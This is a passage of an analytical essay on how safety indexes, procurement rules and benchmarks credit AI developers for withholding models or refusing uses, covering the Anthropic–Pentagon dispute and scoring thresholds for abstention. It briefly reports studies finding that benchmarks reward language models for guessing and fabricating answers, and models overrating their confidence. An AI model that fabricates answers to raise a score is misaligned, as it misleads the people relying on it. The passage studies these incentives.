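One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind restore their commitments. Yet these four companies have the four best grades for safety frameworks, from Anthropic's B- to Meta's C-. xAI got a D. Its framework allows that the benefits of deployment may outweigh a risk found in testing. The four companies with no framework of their own got a D- or an F.

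That order is reasonable, since a weakened framework still contains more than no framework. But it means nobody can tell how much the reviewers lowered Anthropic's score for weakening its framework. They may have taken off a third of a grade or a whole grade.

The institute also says that companies without a framework got a small increase for signing joint commitments. Mistral got an F despite signing one of the strictest, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, under which a company should not develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risks below its own thresholds. Mistral has published no such thresholds, so its promise doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

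Anthropic defends its new wording by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that strict measures taken by one of them regardless of what the others do could be counterproductive. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes its customers and its lead, the world may be no safer. The reviewers answer that if every company makes its caution depend on its rivals, no company has to go first, and standards fall everywhere. The disagreement is about how much one company's pause influences the others, which the index does not measure.

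A rater can partly avoid the question by deciding what the score measures. If it measures the risk that a company itself creates, an unconditional promise deserves more credit than a conditional one, whatever rivals do. Scoring total risk would require a forecast of how rivals would respond, which hardly anyone could check.

In 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to hold back dangerous models, but it also held one back, Mythos Preview. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." His remark fairly describes how the companies' written pledges were changing, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview.

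Withholding a risky model and promising to withhold future ones both deserve points. Withholding a model reduces risk today, and outsiders can check that it happened. A promise is useful because it covers the next model, when competition may be fiercer and the company's leaders may have changed. A company that withheld one model voluntarily, outside its own policy, hasn't committed to doing so again. Raters who rely mostly on documents will notice a weakened promise but can easily miss a withheld model.

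### Refusing military uses

The reviewers explicitly credited one refusal under Current Harms, praising Anthropic for "good hard red lines around issues such as domestic surveillance." Those limits were unusually visible because Anthropic had kept them through its dispute with the Pentagon. Its B- was the highest grade in the Current Harms domain.

The same reviewers criticized the military work Anthropic accepted, including a reported link between its model and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that its model was involved. According to the institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped their bans on military use. Mistral earns 10–15% of its revenue from defense, and its chief executive says choices about deployment are not the company's business.

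So Anthropic, which set limits, faced more scrutiny in this area than Mistral, which disclaimed responsibility. It's hard to call that a penalty for restraint, because the criticism concerned a use Anthropic had allowed, and its grade stayed well above Mistral's F. Still, a published limit gives reviewers a standard to judge the company by. A rater who wants companies to publish limits should ask all of them the same questions about military customers, including those that have set no limits.

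### Mistral's complaint about open-weight models

Mistral makes the opposite objection. It told Axios that the index penalizes its approach of releasing models with open weights. Anyone can download the numbers that make up such a model, run it on their own computers and modify it. Mistral's customers can add the safety controls their own setting requires, and the company argues that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

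The benchmarks test the model as Mistral publishes it, so Mistral gets no credit when a bank adds its own filters. The indicator on fine-tuning also treats releasing weights as a hazard, because users can remove the safeguards. The institute records that Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai released the full weights of their frontier models without protection against tampering.

But open release doesn't explain Mistral's last place. Z.ai also publishes its frontier weights and came fifth, ahead of Alibaba and xAI, which keep theirs private. On AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, Z.ai scored 0.94, the highest of the eight tested companies, while Mistral scored 0.40. Mistral had the worst average in all four collections of benchmarks. It also has no safety framework of its own and didn't answer the institute's survey, neither of which has to do with open weights.

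The index also gives companies credit for open weights in its indicator on user privacy, because a hospital or law firm can then run the model without sending confidential data to the developer. The possible effect on Mistral's rank is small. If the reviewers had raised its Current Harms grade from an F to a C, its overall score would have risen by at most a third of a point, from 0.33 to about 0.67, which is roughly level with xAI and still behind Alibaba.

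Anyone who wants to reward abstention should answer Mistral's broader point. A withheld model is available to its developer and perhaps a few chosen partners, so withholding concentrates whatever advantage the model gives. Credit for withholding should therefore depend on how the developer uses the model internally and selects its partners. However, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Publishing the weights gives up the option of abstaining later, and a safety rating can reasonably count that against the developer.

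### SaferAI's scores for written frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, scores only the text of companies' safety frameworks. It has assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own Safety Frameworks domain, but its own reviewers do the scoring. The indicators cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable and reduces them, and who is responsible.

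The second of these areas matters most for abstention. A company should set measurable limits in advance and pair each with a required response. For example, it might commit to not deploying a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. The company thus decides before a crisis when it must stop or add protection, so that nobody has to improvise under commercial pressure.

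Almost any developer can write a rule for withholding a model, even if its models are nowhere near the limit, so few criteria are inapplicable in the way that payment approvals are inapplicable to a hospital without agents. A company earns points for a specific promise to withhold a model, but not for actually withholding one unless it also writes that into its framework. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview did not stem from its scaling policy, so it wouldn't raise that policy's score. When Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may" in its framework and then dropped the sentence, the framework became weaker by these criteria, even if the company would still stop in practice.

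A developer with a framework thus loses nothing by withholding a model. The company at risk is one that has no framework because it has decided not to build dangerous models. As long as SaferAI scores only published frameworks, it won't rate such a company. If a buyer treated the missing score as a zero, the penalty would come from the buyer rather than from SaferAI. The company could protect itself with little effort by publishing a short framework that lists the models it will not build and the conditions under which it would reconsider.

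### Points for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, which cover what goes into a developer's main model, the model itself, and how people access and use it. A developer earns no point simply for withholding a model or promising to, though a public statement about either might earn one.

The index has a good precedent for scoring inapplicable items. In 2024, developers that stated they used no data labor earned the points for that item. A company that said nothing earned no points, whether or not it employed data workers. This rule separates organizations that have considered the question from those that left it blank. Scoring every inapplicable item as zero, or excluding it, would treat the two groups alike.

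For a dangerous capability, a rater would need more evidence than a developer's statement. A developer with no public model could also lose points on the indicators about use, because it has no users to report on. Its score depends on whether the researchers accept "none" as an answer for those indicators too.

The index measures openness, so a company that releases a model with weak safeguards and documents everything will score higher than one that withholds its model and explains nothing. That ranking is correct as a measure of transparency. The index isn't presented as a measure of safety, and a buyer who used it as one would be misreading the score.

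### Commitments to the White House

The scorecard of voluntary commitments rates 16 companies on what they have publicly disclosed about keeping eight promises they made to the White House. The companies get no points for making the promises, because all 16 did.

Withholding a model fits one of the commitments but can make another harder to meet. The first is to invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, which a developer withholding a model has every reason to do. It would earn credit by describing those protections publicly, although it has good security reasons to keep the description vague. The second is to develop and deploy AI systems that help with society's greatest challenges, such as treating cancer or limiting climate change. A company that deployed nothing would have trouble showing that it had kept this commitment.

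A low score on the second of these would be accurate, since the company promised to deploy something useful. It would penalize restraint only if a reader took the total as a safety grade. A developer that withholds one model and sells others, as Anthropic did, can meet this commitment with the models it sells. Again, only a company that releases nothing risks a low score, and such a company had little reason to sign.

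### AI Lab Watch after September 2025

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated what leading developers do to prevent catastrophic risks. Stein-Perlman last updated it on September 15, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. That was almost seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about a year before OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so its scores reflect neither decision.

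The AI Safety Index still uses part of the project, Stein-Perlman's list of technical safety research. The institute has extended the list to May 2026 and counts 46 publications for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind and 28 for OpenAI. Withholding a model has no direct effect on this count. The list excludes documents that developers publish about individual models, so the long system card on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview does not add to Anthropic's total.

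### Is there a penalty?

| System | Item that does not apply | Promise to withhold | Actual withholding | Penalty for abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Each reviewer decides | Earns credit | No visible credit, except for refusing some military uses | Possible for a developer with nothing on sale; not shown for Anthropic |
| SaferAI | Rarely arises, because a company can write its rules in advance | Earns points if it is specific | Earns nothing by itself | Absent for a developer with a framework; one without a framework is unrated |
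| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A statement of "none" has earned points | Earns nothing by itself | Earns nothing by itself | Possible on indicators about use |
| White House commitments | Depends on how the scorers read each commitment | Earns nothing by itself | May earn points through disclosed security for unreleased weights | Possible on the commitment to deploy |
| AI Lab Watch | No scoring since September 2025 | Too late to count | Too late to count | Absent for decisions made in 2026 |

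None of the five systems has a documented case of a developer ranking below a careless rival because it withheld a model. The documented problem is milder, in that developers get credit for writing that they would withhold a model but little or no visible credit for withholding one.

The institute could fix much of this in its next company survey. The last one had 35 questions, three of them about internal deployment. The institute could add a fourth asking which finished models the company has decided not to release, what evidence led to that decision, and who is using those models.

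## Purchasing criteria and suppliers that refuse some uses

Unlike the five rating systems, a customer can take a contract away from an AI company. A customer also needs something done, and one that rejects a company for not selling agents may need an agent. Whether a purchasing rule unfairly penalizes restraint therefore depends on whether the task requires the capability the supplier withholds.

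### From a need to a contract

A public buyer usually starts with a task, such as answering residents' questions about building permits, and turns it into three kinds of condition. A bid that misses any mandatory requirement is rejected. The buyer ranks the remaining bids using scored criteria. The winner must then accept the contract terms, which include what the buyer may do with the product.

| Condition | Example | Effect on a supplier that holds back |
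|---|---|---|
| Mandatory requirement | The software must file applications without human help | A supplier without agents is out before anyone reads its safety evidence |
| Scored criterion | Up to 20 points for agent features | The supplier can bid but starts up to 20 points behind |
| Contract term | The buyer may use the product for any lawful purpose | The supplier must drop its limits or walk away, even if it had the best bid |

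A contract term isn't scored, so someone checking a tender for fairness can easily miss it. It can also exclude a supplier over uses unrelated to the purchase. If a ministry's lawyers put the same wording into every contract, a supplier that won't let its software choose military targets could lose a contract for translating letters.

### A tender with twenty points for agents

Suppose a city wants software that answers residents' questions about permits. City staff will still handle the applications, so the task doesn't need an agent. But the city copied its criteria from another tender, and they award 20 points for agent features, such as filing an application for a resident.

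Alder, one of the two bidders, doesn't sell AI agents because it hasn't found a reliable way to stop them from filing the wrong form. Birch, the other bidder, sells an agent with few controls. The safety questions cover residents' data, testing and the correction of mistakes, so they apply to both bidders.

| Criterion | Points available | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | 35 | 30 | 28 |
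| Safety | 25 | 23 | 11 |
| Price | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent features | 20 | 0 | 17 |
| **Total** | **100** | **69** | **72** |

Birch wins by three points because of a feature the city won't use. Alder leads by 14 on the other 80 points, so Birch wins whenever it earns more than 14 of the 20 points for agent features. If the agent features had been worth 15 points, Birch would have earned only 12.75 for them and Alder would have won. With a lead of ten points, Alder would have lost even at that lower weight.

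The better fix is to drop the agent criterion, because the task doesn't need an agent. Alder then has 69 of 80 points (86%) and Birch has 55 (69%).

The city should also score safety separately. If Alder hadn't bid, Birch would have won with only 44% of the safety points. The city can prevent this by requiring every bidder to earn at least 60% of them, then ranking those that pass on accuracy and price. One drawback is that Alder's 92% for safety would give it no advantage over a bidder with 61%. To reduce this problem, the city can announce in advance that it will choose the safer of two bids that finish within, say, three points of each other.

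Suppose the same city also needs software to reschedule the next morning's building inspections when a storm warning arrives overnight and no staff are on duty. The software has to change the calendar by itself, so the city makes this ability mandatory. The city is entitled to reject Alder's bid because Alder can't meet this real need, though it may have excellent reasons for not selling agents. Birch can do the task but still has to reach the safety minimum, which now includes questions about control of the agent. If a third company, Cedar, offers an agent and earns 80% for safety, it should win. If only Birch can do the task, the city should keep someone on call until a safer product appears.

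A buyer can easily mistake a preferred technology for a need. The requirement "the software must act autonomously" describes a product. If the city instead specified the result it needs, such as "inspections must be moved by 7 a.m.," a supplier could bid with a simple rule-based script or a night-shift employee. If neither could do the job, the city would have good evidence that it needs an agent.

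The city should also decide what happens to features it doesn't need. If Birch improved its safety score and won the first tender, its agent would come with the software, and the contract should require Birch to switch the agent off.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Alder lost its tender because of a scored criterion, whereas the Pentagon already liked Anthropic's product and their dispute was over a contract term.

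US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

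In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording in all its contracts for AI services, which extended the demand to every supplier.

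The company's chief executive gave a different kind of reason for each exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei argued that where this is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was mainly about reliability. He accepted that such weapons might one day be essential to national defense, but said current models weren't dependable enough and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them.

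How a buyer can respond depends on the supplier's reason for refusing a use. If a supplier bars its model from weapons because the model is unreliable, it could lift that limit once tests showed the model had become reliable enough, but testing would not settle whether the government should combine everyone's records.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The argument was therefore largely about who would decide what counted as either one. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might be defining "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic told the magazine that the Pentagon's compromise came with legal wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards whenever it liked.

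On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused the demand but offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

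### More than a lost contract

Hegseth could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. Instead, on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from supplying certain military systems directly or through contractors.

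The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. This is the injured party's estimate, but it indicates how much more a supplier can lose from such a designation than from a failed bid.

The government's actions didn't always match its warnings. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close." In April, officials discussed using Mythos Preview, and news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

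Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Possible source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation of a product |
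| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the government's measures "illegal and baseless." It accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI supplier, but held that the government could not punish a company for criticizing it. The court noted that the government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which Michael completed after two of the three measures had been announced or decided. It also saw no evidence that the Pentagon had considered milder steps.

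The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a national-security risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

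The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, and its argument from the timeline is fairly strong. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by giving it more work. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long article in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic only after the company refused the contract term.

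The D.C. Circuit's finding that the refusal itself led to the exclusion is in one way worse for suppliers that refuse some uses than a finding of retaliation. If the California court is right that the motive was retaliation, a company that kept its limits and stayed quiet might only have lost the contract.

In dissent, Judge Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. Nearby words such as "sabotage" suggested to Henderson that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government disliked. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

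Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, so Anthropic's victory in California did not end its exclusion. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quotes Michael saying a week later that the company was still a designated risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on November 20. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive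 branch.

### Whether a supplier's control over its model is a risk

In addition to its contract argument, the government argued in Michael's memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior, in the middle of a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government.

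An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that the software might stop working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

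A supplier could affect a buyer's work in several ways, and the evidence about each is different.

| Source of the risk | The government's concern | Anthropic's reply, or the evidence | Question for every bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model already in use | Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down the models on military systems | Who can change the model after installation? |
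| Training of the next version | Anthropic could build new restrictions into it | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each version before approving it | Can the buyer test a new version and keep the old one in the meantime? |
| Refusals built into the current version | Claude has refused tasks from government users | In one case, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem | Which of the buyer's own tasks does the model refuse? |
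| Limits in the contract | The Pentagon was unsure whether they covered an ongoing operation | The limits concern two broad uses, not individual operations | Who decides what a limit means, and how quickly? |

Anthropic has a much stronger argument than the government on whether it could access its models while the military was using them. The California court found it undisputed that the company had no such access, and the government backed away from its claim that it did. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on military systems and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do.

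The concern about future versions is harder to dismiss. Anthropic denied that it had a "kill switch," but the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. Testing helps but may not reveal everything. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports the government's argument that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate the way it evaluates hardware.

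But every company that trains models has this power. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company. A defender of the D.C. ruling could say that Anthropic's refusal was relevant evidence, because a supplier that has turned down a lawful use is more likely to train its next model to refuse it. That suspicion is reasonable, though Anthropic had announced its two limits and offered to keep supplying Claude during a transition. A supplier with unannounced limits would be a worse risk, and a buyer that punishes announced ones gives suppliers a reason to hide their restrictions.

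The Pentagon did need certainty. A commander can't plan around a tool that might not be available, and "mass surveillance" has no obvious boundary. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic has said it never wanted a role in operational decisions. But if Michael's account is right, the offer would have given the company a say in some urgent cases, which the Pentagon had good reason to dislike.

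The Pentagon and Anthropic could have dealt with most of this in the contract by defining the prohibited uses precisely, agreeing that the Pentagon would not need to ask Anthropic for permission during operations, and leaving the Pentagon to buy another product for the prohibited uses. If the Pentagon had still found the limits unworkable, it could have chosen another supplier without treating Anthropic as a threat.

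The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into every possible use of Claude by each major contractor. That is understandable in a crisis, but the inquiry is much easier in an ordinary purchase, because the buyer knows its intended uses and can compare them with the supplier's exclusions before signing.

### American rules on buying and using AI

For most federal agencies outside the military, the main guidance comes from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) favors adoption and directs large agencies to publish strategies for removing barriers to AI and making their applications more mature. This resembles the adoption ladders described earlier, although the memorandum does not score agencies on how many systems they use.

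The same memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, provide human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. If it can't meet these conditions, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. An agency that declines a high-impact use because it lacks these safeguards is therefore following the rules. But these requirements don't cover national security systems, the area in which the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed.

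A companion memorandum on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), favors requirements that describe the performance an agency needs, which would help a bidder like Alder. It also advises agencies to make suppliers give notice before adding new AI features to a product, so that an agency that has decided against AI agents doesn't acquire one through an update. The memorandum has no general rule that disqualifies a supplier for refusing some uses. A later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies to obtain a language model's acceptable use policy, which normally lists the uses the supplier prohibits, so an agency can learn about a limit before it buys.

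The Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), Hegseth's order of January 9, requires the "any lawful use" contract term and directly rewards speed. It calls for suppliers to make their latest models available to the military within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. It also argues that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, in which a model doesn't fully behave as its makers intend.

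The 30-day period starts when a model goes on public sale, so the criterion doesn't penalize a developer that withholds a model from everyone. It does penalize a developer that releases a model to the public and then spends three months testing a military version, even though errors in a military system could kill people. The Pentagon could keep most of the benefit of speed by pausing the 30-day period while a supplier completes safety tests that both sides have agreed on.

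The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies buy through, proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases. Its draft clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would let the government use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose. It would also bar the AI from refusing a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The draft covers refusals built into the model as well as limits in the contract. A company selling permit software could fail to qualify because its AI has a prohibition, even if no permit office would encounter it.

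### European rules

The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* on public procurement requires scored criteria and special contract conditions to be linked to the subject matter of the contract, and the buyer must normally publish the weights in advance. If the city in the example were in the EU, Alder could argue that points for an unused agent have no such link. Alder might lose because the agent is part of the product on offer, but the city would have to explain why the feature deserved 20 points. The city would find it harder to defend a demand to use the permit software for any lawful purpose.

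The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also gives a supplier's limits some legal weight. The supplier states a system's intended purpose, and organizations that use high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions. Under an American "any lawful use" clause, by contrast, the buyer decides on the use and the supplier agrees in advance. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the comparison is imperfect for the Pentagon dispute, and European defense ministries may demand terms much like Hegseth's.

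| Rules | Do they reward speed or breadth of adoption? | May an agency decline a high-risk use? | Does refusing some uses disqualify a bidder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget memoranda | They encourage wider use but don't score it | Yes, and it must stop a high-impact use that lacks safeguards, unless it has a waiver | Not as a general rule |
| Pentagon AI strategy | Yes, through the 30-day criterion | It treats delay as the greater risk | Yes, if the bidder won't accept "any lawful use" |
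| General Services Administration draft clause | No | The clause binds suppliers, not agencies | Yes, in effect |
| EU procurement directive and AI Act | No | Yes, since neither requires an agency to use AI | Only if the buyer sets a relevant condition that the bidder can't meet |

### A narrower lawful-use clause

A buyer can get most of the certainty it wants without requiring suppliers to permit every lawful use. Each bidder would list the uses it prohibits and the tasks its model is trained to refuse. A listed item would count against the bidder only if it overlapped with a task in the tender. The contract would permit every lawful use not on the list, and the supplier couldn't add to the list during the contract without the buyer's consent.

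Under this clause, Anthropic could supply Claude for intelligence analysis or planning, which the Pentagon was already using it for, as long as the work didn't involve mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic would fail a tender for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and the Pentagon would be right to reject the bid. The clause would work less well for a general-purpose platform such as GenAI.mil, because the buyer can't list every task in advance. The buyer would instead have to judge how likely it is to need an excluded use, and whether it could get another supplier's model in time.

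## Setting the value of abstaining so that neither recklessness nor inaction pays

Alder lost the city's first tender because it earned nothing for declining to sell agents, while Birch earned 17 points for an agent with few controls. A rater can prevent such results by giving abstention some value. But if that value is too high, organizations get the best score by doing nothing, even when they could safely use a capability that would help people.

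### How sure an organization must be

Suppose a rater gives 1 point for a deployment that turns out safe, subtracts *L* points for one that does harm, and gives *a* points for abstaining. An organization thinks its deployment will be safe with probability *p*. If it deploys, its average score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*L*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

An organization that cares only about its score deploys when this is more than *a*, which means when

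*p* > (*a* + *L*) / (1 + *L*).

| Penalty for harm (*L*) | Credit for abstaining (*a*) | Confidence needed to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any chance above 0% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% |
| Any | 1 | No deployment can beat abstaining |

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a recognition system should decline to answer.

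Only the threshold affects the decision. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that any three scores that rank success above abstention, and failure no higher than abstention, reduce to a single threshold. Scores of 1, 0 and −3 for success, abstention and failure therefore create the same incentive as scores of 100, 75 and 0. A rater whose scale runs from 0 to 100 needs something like the second set to get a threshold of 75%, even though it may look far too generous to abstainers.

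The right threshold depends on how much damage a failure does compared with the good a success does. Suppose the hospital is considering an agent that sorts referral letters, and a failure would do three times as much damage as a success would do good. Deployment breaks even at 75% confidence, the threshold for *L* = 3 and *a* = 0. If the rater adds a credit of 0.2 for abstaining, a hospital that is 78% confident would average 0.12 by deploying and 0.2 by abstaining. It would therefore keep sorting letters by hand, even though the agent would do more good than harm on average.

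So a penalty that matches the harm needs no bonus for abstaining. A bonus helps when the rater can't make the penalty large enough. To reach a threshold *t*, the rater needs

*a* = *t*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.5 if the penalty is 1 and 0.75 if there is no penalty.

Many ratings can't impose the full penalty because they have a minimum score. If a company has only 1 point from other items and its total can't fall below zero, it loses only 1 point instead of 3 for a harmful deployment, and it can expect to gain by deploying whenever it is more than 50% confident that the deployment won't cause harm. The companies with the worst records, such as Mistral, which is already last in the AI Safety Index, therefore have the least to lose.

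### Tests of language models

Language models face a similar choice whenever they are unsure of an answer, and researchers can ask them thousands of questions under different scoring rules. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make up plausible falsehoods partly because most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know." A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know," but perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains a made-up fact.

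They propose instructing the model, in each question, to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The penalty is then 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate test for made-up answers can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. A prize for restraint, published beside an unchanged safety ranking, would probably have the same weakness.

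A later paper by the same team, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested stated penalties on four leading models released in 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers don't match. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, it raised every model's score, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer choosing by score alone would therefore adopt the safeguard only under the stated penalty.

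The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to the penalty. The models answered almost everything, even as the penalty varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The researchers then made the decision themselves by comparing each model's stated confidence with the threshold. On a set of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, probably because they overrated their own answers. Taking the decision away from an overconfident party helps, but much less if the outsider still relies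 on that party's estimate of *p*.

Moon separated the effect of offering an option to abstain from the effect of the stakes, which the other experiments had combined. Across 12 versions of small open models, at a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were abstaining because the prompt gave them that option, almost regardless of the stated threshold.

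A penalty for errors and a reward for abstaining are interchangeable in the formula, but they may not be in practice. Moon reports that *I-CALM* (2026) found that models responded far more to the reward than to the penalty. Moon infers from that paper's data that having a reward for abstaining may matter more than its size, which would fit the weak effect of the threshold in Moon's own test.

Training seems to work better than instructions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewarding a model for abstaining when it was likely to be wrong. The model's confident errors fell, and its accuracy on questions it knew stayed about the same.

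If companies behaved like Moon's models, adding the answer "we have decided not to deploy this" to a questionnaire would matter more than setting its exact point value. Moon tested small models on trivia, so applying the result to companies is a guess, though an easy one to test. Moon's other warning, that a high abstention rate didn't show that the models were abstaining on the right questions, applies more directly. A rater who counts how many companies choose the new answer won't know whether they withheld the right capabilities.

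### Why organizations are harder to score

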